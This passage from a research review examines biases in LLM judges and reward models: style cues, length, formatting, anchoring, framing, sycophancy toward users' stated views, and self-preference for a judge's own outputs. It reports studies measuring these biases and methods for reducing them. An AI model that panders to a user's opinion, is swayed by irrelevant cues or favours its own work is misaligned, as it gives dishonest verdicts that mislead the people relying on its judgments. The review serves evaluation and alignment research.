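| Confident tone | 35.3 | 17.7 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| Citations | 28.2 | 12.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 10.6 | 3.1 |
| Emotional tone | 22.3 | 10.6 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| "Wait" phrase | 13.5 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
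| All twelve cues | 35.2 | 22.2 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 10.2 |

The four stronger models are about a third as sensitive overall as GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the improvement is very uneven. Specific-looking detail misleads GPT-3.5-Turbo on nearly half of the comparisons it otherwise gets right but hardly affects Kimi K2 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Formatting still reverses 22.1% of Claude's correct verdicts, about the same share as for Qwen3-8B, a far less accurate judge. Length still has a strong effect on o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and the "wait" phrase affects Claude about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

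A likely reason for the difference is that a judge can check only some cues against facts. A model that has stored more facts is more likely to detect a false figure or an invented reference, but those facts don't help it discount headings and bold type, which make no factual claim. Zhou and colleagues explain the results on specific-looking detail similarly, though they did not test this explanation directly.

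The sensitivity rate includes some noise, so accuracy over all twelve cues is a useful second measure. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right on 69.1% of the original pairs and 47.6% of the pairs with cues added, which is worse than guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 83.9% to 81.8%. The older model therefore lost about ten times as much accuracy as the newer one, while their sensitivity rates differ by a factor of about three and a half. The loss of accuracy probably understates the bias, because a rewritten pair stayed in the benchmark only if Gemini 2.5 Pro judged it correctly, and so the rewritten pairs may be easier than the originals.

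### Training at a fixed size

Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B differ widely in bias sensitivity even when they are almost equally accurate. Two of them judged 83.1% and 83.0% of the original pairs correctly, but their sensitivity rates were 23.3% and 11.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate, which belonged to a Skywork model, to a larger and more carefully filtered set of human preferences. Training a model specifically to judge doesn't guarantee a low rate either. Auto-J, a judge with 13 billion parameters, had a rate of 38.5%, and Prometheus 2, with 7 billion, had 42.4%, both higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

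The researchers then trained judges to resist the cues. They started from a different collection of preferences and had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers that looked plausible and prominently displayed one of the cues. GPT-4o then checked the new material and discarded 11.9% of it because the answers' quality ranking had changed. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate about a hundred examples of GPT-4o's reasoning for each cue. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several verdicts on each pair of answers. It gained 1 point for a correct verdict, got none for a wrong one, and lost half a point for a badly formatted reply.

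The columns below show accuracy on the original pairs and on the same pairs with the cue added. OffsetBias is an earlier set of attractive but wrong answers, and the model learned from it only by imitation.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Imitation stage only | 26.4% | 72.8% | 60.8% |
| Both stages, no cue data | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
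| OffsetBias | 20.5% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only, with cue data | 12.7% | 71.7% | 76.5% |
| Both stages, with cue data | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

Ordinary training in judgement lowered sensitivity by about six points, and the cue data lowered it by another ten, to 10.8%. That is close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 10.2%, although the small judge is still much less accurate on the original pairs.

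The last column, however, shows that this judge did 5.3 points better with the cues than without them. A judge that had learned to ignore the cues should do about equally well either way. The easier rewritten pairs can't fully explain the difference, because the judge trained without cue data lost accuracy on the same pairs. The model had probably learned to treat the cues as a sign of a bad answer. In the style tests, as in training, the cue is always on the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes cues can score as well as one that ignores them. But a judge that penalizes cues might also mark down a correct answer for citing real sources. Testing the judge with the cue on the better answer would show which of the two it had learned.

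Training with cue data may make a model slightly worse at judging in general. On four general tests of judging, the model trained with cue data agreed with the reference labels slightly less often than the one trained without it. On JudgeBench, for example, the rates were 49.7% and 53.4%, both well above the untrained model's 37.1%. A larger share of cue data lowered agreement further on some tests. With equal amounts of cue data and ordinary data, agreement on one of the four fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

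Judges that output a score instead of a written verdict need a different method. For each question, training compares the score of the better answer, s⁺, with the score of the ordinary worse answer, s⁻, and with the scores s̃ of the worse answers that carry a cue. The quantity to minimise is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(s̃/τ)) ]

where τ, set at 0.5, controls how sharply the formula responds to differences in score. L is small only when the better answer scores well above all the others, including the ones with a cue. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, this method brought sensitivity down from 30.4% without the cue data to 12.2% with it. The data again did most of the work, since an older formula that compares only two answers at a time reached 14.4% with the same data.

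### What happens as judges get larger

Zhou and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, with or without cues. Sensitivity to the cues fell noticeably with size in judges that write a verdict, but was low at every size and changed little in judges that output a score.

The models in this comparison all come from one family, but they all received the bias-aware training. The decline could mean that larger models are less easily misled, or only that they learn more from that training. The flat result for scoring judges suggests that the right training can make size nearly irrelevant to this measure, at least for the cues the training covers.

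*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 models without such training, using a system that searches for biases automatically. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites wrong answers to appeal to a known bias. The judge then picks a winner and explains its choice. When the judge is wrong, the larger model uses the explanation to propose new biases, such as a tendency to overvalue novel information. The system keeps a proposed bias if adding the feature it favors to the wrong answers in JudgeBench raises the judge's error rate.

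| Judge | Biases found | Errors, original | Errors, with biases | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% | 4.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% | 4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% | 10.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% | 5.8 points |

The falling number of biases is doubtful evidence for Lai and colleagues' view that stronger models judge more stably, because any increase in errors counted as a bias. The smallest model was close to guessing, and a harmless rewrite will raise a guessing judge's error rate about half the time by chance.

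The size of the increase is also hard to interpret. A model that is already wrong half the time has little accuracy to lose, which may be why the smallest one appears so robust. This problem matters less between 7 and 14 billion parameters, where the larger model's advantage of nearly six points disappeared once the wrong answers carried the biases found for each model. The comparison isn't exact, because each judge was tested with its own list of biases, but it doesn't support the idea that size alone protects a judge. Qwen3-8B, from a newer generation, did better under the same treatment than the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

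Weaknesses found in the smallest judge also appeared in much stronger ones. The researchers took ten biases from Qwen2.5-1.5B, used them to rewrite wrong answers in JudgeBench, and kept the pairs that misled Qwen3-32B whichever answer came first. People then removed faulty items, leaving 1,178 pairs. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer on 74.7% of them, far more often than chance, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 did so on only 20.4%. The pairs were chosen to mislead, so these rates would not occur in ordinary use, but the gap between the two models is too large for the selection alone to explain.

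Judges that read images as well as text allow another comparison of sizes. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had such models score answers from 1 to 10, then score them again after a change that should not matter, such as a redundant caption in the question or a few of its words printed on the picture. If the score moves from y to ŷ, then

stability = 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

For example, a drop from 8 to 7 gives 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. Averaged over the four kinds of change, stability rose from 0.76 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 0.86 in the 72-billion-parameter version, and from 0.87 to 0.94 between the same two sizes of LLaVA-Critic. It stayed at about 0.82 across three sizes of InternVL3.5, from 8 to 30 billion parameters.

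The gains in the first two families look less impressive because the 72-billion models' scores varied only about half as much or less from one answer to the next, which left them less room to shift for any reason. When Lee and colleagues replaced the picture with an unrelated one, which ought to lower the score, the larger model in each family lowered it less than the smaller one did, so some of the extra stability comes from responding less to the evidence.

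### Has the preference for long answers disappeared?

Norman and colleagues reach the most optimistic conclusion about length. They audited 21 judges and measured verbosity bias as the correlation, over the MT-Bench pairs, between the difference in length of the two answers and the verdict. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. The highest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and all but three judges were below 0.005. They contrast this with studies from around 2023 that attributed 20–40% of variance to such effects, and infer that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially within two generations of models. However, they used a single set of instructions and do not regard the problem as solved in general.

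The two sets of figures use different scales. A correlation of r explains r² of the variance, so 20–40% of variance corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.63, and a correlation of 0.01 explains only 0.01% of variance. Taken literally, the share of variance explained has fallen by a factor of more than a thousand. The audit itself shows little sign of such a trend. Its oldest judges, from spring 2024, already have correlations close to zero, so the evidence for improvement comes entirely from comparing the audit with other people's tests.

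The correlations are also suspiciously small. Even if length had no effect on the judges' choices, chance alone would produce correlations of about 1/√2391, or 0.02, in either direction in a sample of 2,391 pairs. More than half of the 21 judges should then exceed 0.01, but only one does. A coincidence is less unlikely than it seems, because the judges all judged the same pairs and their results are therefore not independent. But even a fair judge need not score zero. If the better answers in MT-Bench tend to be somewhat longer, a judge that usually agrees with the experts will favour longer answers too.

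One possible explanation is an error in how the calculation combines the two orders. Suppose a judge always chooses the longer answer, and one answer has 300 words and the other 200. With the longer answer first, the length difference (first minus second) is +100 and the first answer wins. With the order reversed, the difference is −100 and the second answer wins, so length predicts the verdict perfectly. If a program reversed the answers but not the sign of the difference, the two cases would cancel and this judge would score zero for length bias. For other judges, only a small effect would remain, from pairs on which the verdict changed with the order. This is a conjecture, but Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would allow anyone to check it.

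### Tests that hold the content fixed

Five of the audited models also took part in a comparison by Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its main title with the study of position bias by Shi and colleagues. Soumik built pairs in which neither answer should win. For length, a model expanded answers of about 64 words to about 178 without adding facts. For style, the same content appeared once as plain prose and once in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. The score for each feature is

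bias score = P(prefers the answer with the feature) − P(prefers the other)

so +1 means that the judge always prefers the longer or formatted answer, and 0 means no overall preference.

| Judge | Length correlation in the audit | Bias score, longer answer | Bias score, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
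| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, chance can produce a length score of nearly 0.3 in either direction, so only Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro show a clear length preference. In the audit, however, Llama had one of the lowest correlations. Some of this disagreement is expected because length, like position, should matter most when the answers are otherwise equal, and in many MT-Bench pairs they aren't. That would explain a weaker effect in the audit, but hardly one so close to zero.

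The same judges could recognise when extra length made an answer more complete. When Soumik cut complete answers of about 485 words down to 182, every model preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. But Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to discount padding.

Formatting had a stronger effect than length in four of the five judges. The judges may prefer markdown because it is easier to read. The results by topic partly support this, since Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics and showed no preference in creative writing. Two people, one of them Soumik, read 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73–97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Two readers are too few to establish the human rate, especially since they agreed on only about half of the pairs, but the judges were far more uniform than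 the readers.

Other work also found that small and older models favor longer answers. When Lai and colleagues doubled the length of wrong answers in another benchmark, RewardBench, the error rate rose from 24.9% to 58.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 34.7% to 65.7% for Mistral 7B. Cutting the lengthened answers back to about their original length removed the effect, but it also removed whatever material the extra text contained, so the experiment can't fully separate length from apparent substance.

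Longer answers also win when people judge, which complicates any test on natural pairs. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared spoken replies from dialogue systems. Human listeners preferred the longer reply by a margin of 12.9 percentage points. Among the models that judged the recordings, the margin was 17.3 points for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini clearly favoured long replies less than the listeners did, and the other two models' differences from the listeners are within the margin of error, so these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that model judges are more biased toward length than people are.

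Gemini 2.5 Pro had the weakest preference for length among the speech judges but one of the strongest in Soumik's written pairs. The tests differ in too many ways to explain the contrast, but it suggests that this preference is not a fixed property of a model. Image judges share the weakness. In a side experiment with five of them, Lee and colleagues found that a wordier version of the same answer swayed verdicts more than a change of order did.

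### Better instructions instead of a better model

Soumik also compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt as the baseline. The alternatives included asking in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts differed, giving the judge a list of criteria to score, requiring step-by-step analysis, and taking a majority vote. Another method combined the criteria and the analysis, and asked in both orders. The tests ran between April and June 2025.

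On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, the combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Llama 3.3 70B gained 4.5 points, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. Flash did as well as Claude at about a fifteenth of the cost per comparison. Some of Flash's gain may come from declaring more ties and not from fairer choices. It declared 17 ties with the plain prompt and 65 with the combined method, while the human reviewers declared 97.

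The best method depended on the material. LLMBar pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially attractive one, so a tie is always wrong. Asking in both orders and declaring ties lowered accuracy there from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. It also weakened the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

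No method reduced the preference for long answers in every model. The combined method, which increased agreement with people the most, shifted four of the five judges toward longer answers: GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.28, Claude Sonnet 4 from −0.12 to +0.14, Llama from +0.44 to +0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from +0.24 to +0.36. Each shift is small for a sample of 50 pairs, but all four are in the same direction. If the people who supplied the labels preferred long answers, a judge could agree with them more often by favoring long answers too.

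## Anchors, framing and the user's opinion

Irrelevant cues can come from the request as well as from the length, formatting and tone of the answers a judge compares. The request may include an unrelated number, a particular wording of the facts, or the user's opinion.

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to shift toward a number mentioned beforehand. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman mentioned either 10 or 65 to people, then asked them what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. People given 65 guessed higher. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) gave language models similar prompts, in which a roulette wheel lands on 10 or 65. The wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so the answer should be the same for both numbers. A judge prone to anchoring might award a claimant more money because someone had mentioned a larger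 sum.

Framing changes a verdict by putting the same facts in different words. One prompt might describe a surgeon whose patients die in 11% of operations, and another a surgeon whose patients survive in 89%. If a model approves only the second surgeon, the writer's choice of words has determined the verdict.

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user. Suppose one user writes "I'm convinced that social media makes teenagers anxious. Does it?" and another writes "I doubt that social media makes teenagers anxious. Does it?" Neither offers any evidence, so both should get the same assessment. A sycophantic judge sides with each user, which disadvantages anyone else with a stake in the answer.

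### Eight biases in 45 models

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of models on such effects in *The Bias is in the Details*. With psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios covering anchoring, framing and six other biases known from research on people. They filled in each scenario 25 ways and presented it at five levels of detail. A program sorted the 45 models' 2.8 million responses into biased, unbiased and unrelated. The share of biased responses ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

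The paper's abstract says that models above 32 billion parameters reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", but its introduction and conclusion say "by up to 39.5%". The figure is exactly the difference between 57.3 and 17.8, so it is almost certainly the gap, in percentage points, between the most and least biased models rather than a share of cases. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of size, because o4-mini's size is undisclosed and the two models come from different developers with different training.

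The Qwen2.5 family allows a cleaner comparison. The table shows the percentage of biased responses. Representativeness means judging by resemblance to a type, such as guessing that the person in overalls is the electrician even though the clothes don't prove it.

| Qwen2.5 model | All eight biases | Anchoring | Framing | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57.3 | 43.7 | 70.4 | 57.2 |
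| 1.5 billion | 54.4 | 44.1 | 86.8 | 52.8 |
| 3 billion | 40.5 | 43.8 | 65.2 | 50.0 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 42.0 | 64.2 | 53.0 |
| 14 billion | 33.7 | 29.7 | 63.5 | 60.9 |
| 32 billion | 30.6 | 27.7 | 39.8 | 59.9 |
| 72 billion | 30.6 | 23.9 | 44.2 | 59.5 |

The average bias falls by nearly half as models grow to 32 billion parameters, then stops falling. But anchoring hardly changes until 14 billion and is still falling at 72 billion, while representativeness bias is slightly worse in the three largest models than in the smallest.

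Knipper and colleagues conclude that the gains shrink beyond 32 billion parameters, but the evidence for that threshold is thin. Only two families in the study, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, include both a 32-billion model and a larger one, and the two DeepSeek-R1 models differ in more than size, because one derives from Qwen and the other from Llama. They also calculate that 56% of the improvement occurs between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. That leaves 44% for the proportionally much smaller increase from 32 to 72 billion, the largest known size in the study, so this figure doesn't by itself show a slowdown. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of biased responses fell from 38.7% at 8 billion parameters to 26.5% at 70 billion, but the study has no model in between, so it's unclear where the fall occurred.

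Training made a large difference too. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, gave fewer biased responses (22.4%) than the larger Qwen2.5-72B. In the framing scenarios, 68.2% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's responses were biased, compared with 32.1% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Model size statistically explained 12% of the variation in framing scores and 2% of the variation in anchoring scores.

Some of the improvement may come from better arithmetic. In the paper's example of framing, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and the other an 83% success rate, and choosing the second counts as bias. A model that can't work out that 11% mortality means 89% success may choose the second surgeon without being drawn to the positive wording. In the loss aversion example, the choice is between a sure 100 coins and a gamble worth 150 on average. Taking the sure 100 counts as bias, though a cautious person could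 reasonably do so. The study also doesn't include versions of the scenarios without the misleading cues, so it can't separate the effect of a cue from errors the model would have made anyway.

More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases. On average, the most detailed prompts lowered the share of biased responses from 39.0% to 34.5%, but they raised it from 33.3% to 46.1% for overattribution. Overattribution is the habit of blaming someone's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain, such as irritability in a job interview.

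### Suggested numbers and random numbers

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, did use control conditions. In 60 of their questions the anchor is a suggested answer. They ask, for instance, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. They put each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and compute

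anchoring index = |median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor| / (high anchor − low anchor)

If the anchors are 500 and 2,500 and the median answers are 900 and 1,900, the index is 0.5. Experiments on people usually find an index of 0.4 to 0.6. A question counts as anchored when the index exceeds 0.4 and the difference is statistically significant.

In the other 40 questions, the anchor is plainly irrelevant. For example, the model is told that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then asked how much a pelican weighs. Each of these questions counts as anchored if the irrelevant number changes the answer by more than 20% on average and the change is statistically significant.

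| Model | Suggested answer | Irrelevant number | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

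The overall range, from 22% to 61% of questions, exaggerates the improvement. The smallest model gave so many unusable replies that its 50% in the first column is based on just two questions, as inferred from the percentages. Its total therefore comes almost entirely from slot-machine questions, while Qwen3's comes mostly from the other type.

The columns are more informative separately. Stronger models have largely learned to ignore a number that obviously has nothing to do with the question, but suggested answers still move them on about a third of questions. One reason may be that a suggestion can be a real hint, since someone who asks whether there are more than 2,500 fjords may know roughly how many there are. Following it is then partly reasonable, but it is still dangerous in a judge, because an interested party can choose the number. (A judge's own earlier scores can also act as anchors,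 which matters more in long contexts.)

The two reasoning models had the lowest totals, but they are also among the largest, so we can't tell from the table whether reasoning or size explains the result. Among very small models, sensitivity to anchors may even increase with size. Of the six models Valencia-Clavijo tested, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, the three largest had the highest combined anchoring scores. Perhaps the smallest models take in too little of the prompt for the anchor to affect them consistently.

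### A biased remark earlier in the conversation

Users often introduce a bias before they ask for a decision, for example with an over-optimistic remark about a deadline. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models on decisions that followed no remark, a neutral remark or a biased one. In each condition, the model answered two versions of a scenario, one neutral and one designed to provoke a bias. A score from 0 (no difference) to 1 measures how much the two answers differed.

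| Model | No remark | Neutral remark | Biased remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

A biased remark influenced the larger Llama less, raising its bias score by 0.022, compared with 0.051 for the smaller one. But the larger model scored higher in all three conditions, so a user who wants the less biased verdict would still choose the smaller model.

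In both Llama models, the neutral remark raised the bias score more than the biased one did. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an openly biased remark makes the model more cautious. They also found no sign that models adopt the user's particular bias. A remark showing loss aversion, for example, did not raise loss aversion more than other biases. Much of the effect apparently comes from having a conversation at all, which is a problem for the many tests that use an isolated prompt. However, the score does not distinguish between directions of bias, so a model that overcorrects also counts as biased.

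### Sympathetic parties in legal cases

A court file can frame a case by how it portrays the people involved. Posner and Saran, in *Judge AI* (2026), gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to professional judges and law students. The case has four versions, which vary whether precedent supports upholding or reversing the conviction and whether the defendant is sympathetic or unsympathetic.

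GPT-4o upheld the conviction significantly more often when precedent supported it, but the defendant's character made no statistically significant difference. The students decided in much the same way. The professional judges were more inclined to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave less weight to precedent. Several other leading models behaved like GPT-4o, according to the follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026).

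The follow-up also tested GPT-5, on a different case in which either the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party. GPT-5 did not favour the sympathetic party, and neither did the human judges. This shows that a model can avoid favouring the sympathetic party when the law gives it something definite to follow. Sympathy might matter more where the legal arguments are evenly balanced, just as answer order matters most between answers of equal quality. The results can't show progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5, because the cases differ and GPT-4o had no detectable bias to improve on.

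Whether a judge should ignore sympathy altogether is a question for legal philosophy. If a court has discretion to show mercy, the defendant's circumstances may be relevant evidence.

### Do larger models agree with the user more?

In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that larger models repeated users' stated views more often than smaller ones. In their test, the user briefly describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or research into language technology. The result suggested that this sycophancy would get worse as models grew.

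Small models can now be just as sycophantic on this test. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran its questions on three recent open models. SmolLM3 3B agreed with the user 91.7% of the time, and OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B each did so 93.5% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Larger models therefore have little room to score higher.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, developed a finer measure, which also covers partial agreement. They chose 349 claims about topics such as nutrition, history and politics, and had models write 32 prompts for each, with users ranging from sceptical to convinced. Two judge models then estimated how confident in the claim the user seemed (v) and how confident the reply sounded (c), both as probabilities. The researchers removed prompts that contained new evidence, since changing one's mind in response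 to evidence isn't sycophancy. For each claim they fitted

log-odds(c) = α + β × log-odds(v)

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. Suppose a user's apparent confidence goes from 50% to 90%. A model that starts at 50% stays there if its score is 0, moves to about 65% if its score is 28, and to 82% if its score is 70.

The study covered 18 models, including eight that were their developers' flagships in August 2026. The table shows a selection. In "conversation", the user asks about the claim. In "instruction", the user sets a task that takes the claim for granted, such as writing a report that argues for discharging a patient because the symptoms "clearly" pose no risk. Botas and colleagues kept only instructions where an accurate view of the claim mattered to the user or the stakes were high.

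| Model | Conversation | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +35 | +84 |
| Grok 4.20 | +19 | +69 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +26 | +70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +23 | +69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +16 | +39 |
| GPT-5.4 | +14 | +32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | +17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |

Newer versions from xAI, Google and OpenAI pander less than older ones. Anthropic's models were already near zero in conversation and stayed there. The developer matters at least as much as the generation, since flagships released in the same month range from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Size seems to matter less. GPT-5.4-mini and the full GPT-5.4 are statistically tied in conversation, although the smaller model scores somewhat higher on instructions.

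A score near zero can result from opposite tendencies that cancel out, as with aggregate position bias. Claude Fable 5 scored +17 on moral claims and +11 on paranormal ones, but −8 on contested social science questions, where it leaned slightly against the user. Every model scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the exact scores.

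For LLM judges, the instruction scores are more worrying than the conversation scores. People who use a model as a judge usually give it a task, and the wording of the task can presuppose the verdict, as when a manager asks for a summary of why an applicant is unsuitable. Every model in the study deferred to the user more when following instructions than in conversation, including those that hardly deferred at all in conversation.

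*SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) reported that sycophancy falls sharply with size among small models. Six models with 450 million to 8 billion parameters scored how well computer-generated portraits matched written descriptions of fantasy characters. The sycophancy rate fell from 22.3% in the smallest model to 6.0% in one with 7 billion parameters, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size was −0.96.

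That correlation depends heavily on the smallest model. Across the other five, it is about −0.71, which is not statistically significant for so few models. Shah and colleagues also measure unsupported praise, which they call sycophancy. They count a judgment as sycophantic when the model gives a score of 70 or more out of 100 but its explanation mentions less than 30% of the described features. This is a real fault in a judge, but no user expresses an opinion in the study, so the result has little bearing on whether larger models repeat users' views.

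The 2022 trend is no longer a good guide to current models. Several of the most advanced ones barely defer to the user in conversation, newer versions mostly defer less, and some small models agree with almost everything on the original questions. On JudgeBiasBench, agreement with the user also misled GPT-3.5-Turbo far more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These results don't show that size itself now reduces sycophancy. Testing that would require a recent family of models in several sizes, all trained the same way, and questions that the small ones don't already fail.

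### Where the agreement comes from

If size doesn't explain sycophancy, training probably does. Developers usually train a model on a large body of text, then on example answers to requests, and then on pairs of answers in which people or models have marked the better one. Many researchers have blamed this last stage, called preference training, because people may reward answers that flatter them.

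Yang and colleagues tested their three open models after each training stage, using the opinion questions and two other tests. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and the other measures excessive validation in personal advice. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the opinion questions, SmolLM3's agreement rose from 71.4% to 91.8% before preference training began. OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards the model for answers a program can check.

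Training on example answers greatly increased validation in personal advice, but it left all three models less likely to give up a correct answer than they had been after the first stage. Preference training may also have influenced the models indirectly, because frontier models that had been through it wrote many of the example answers. All three models are small, and these results may not hold for larger ones.

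*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the human preferences themselves, separating warranted agreement from agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification. In three large datasets, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference, but not all, concerned claims where agreement was appropriate. When users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points.

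Information about the user had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Earlier conversation with a different user also raised it, while long analytical text unrelated to any user lowered it slightly. Models may therefore be less impartial in systems that store information about their users than in tests without any history.

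## Favouring one's own output: why stronger judges are not always fairer

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over equally good output from others. It matters because the same model often both writes and judges, as when a developer has a model grade its own drafts or a benchmark uses one of the models being tested as the judge.

A model's bias towards its own answers is hard to measure because better models also write better answers. If one model gets 90% of questions right and another gets 60%, a fair judge will usually pick the first model's answers, and so will the first model when it is the judge. A raw count of how often models pick their own answers will rise as they improve, even if their bias stays the same.

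Comparing two judges partly solves the problem. Suppose models A and B each summarise a set of articles, and each then judges all the pairs. If A prefers its own summaries 70% of the time and B applies the same standard, B should prefer its own 30% of the time. If the two shares add up to more than 100%, at least one judge favours its own summaries. It may do so because it wrote them, or because it prefers a style that it also writes in.

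### Does recognition cause preference?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found totals above 100% for every pairing of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. They tested whether models prefer their own text because they can recognise it. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. After extra training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, in a nearly linear relationship.

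Swapping the model names on the summaries gave more direct evidence. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labelled with its own name, even when the other model had written it. On the second collection, the swap made no clear difference.

Panickssery and colleagues did not treat the correlation as proof that recognition causes preference. The extra training also made the models generally more confident in their choices, which could have raised both scores. The judges also depended heavily on the order of the summaries. Swapping them reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

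### When the judge's own answer is wrong

When a question has a checkable answer, we can tell whether a judge's preference for its own output is deserved or harmful. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems (MATH500), exam questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of the same seven rival models, with each pair shown in both orders.

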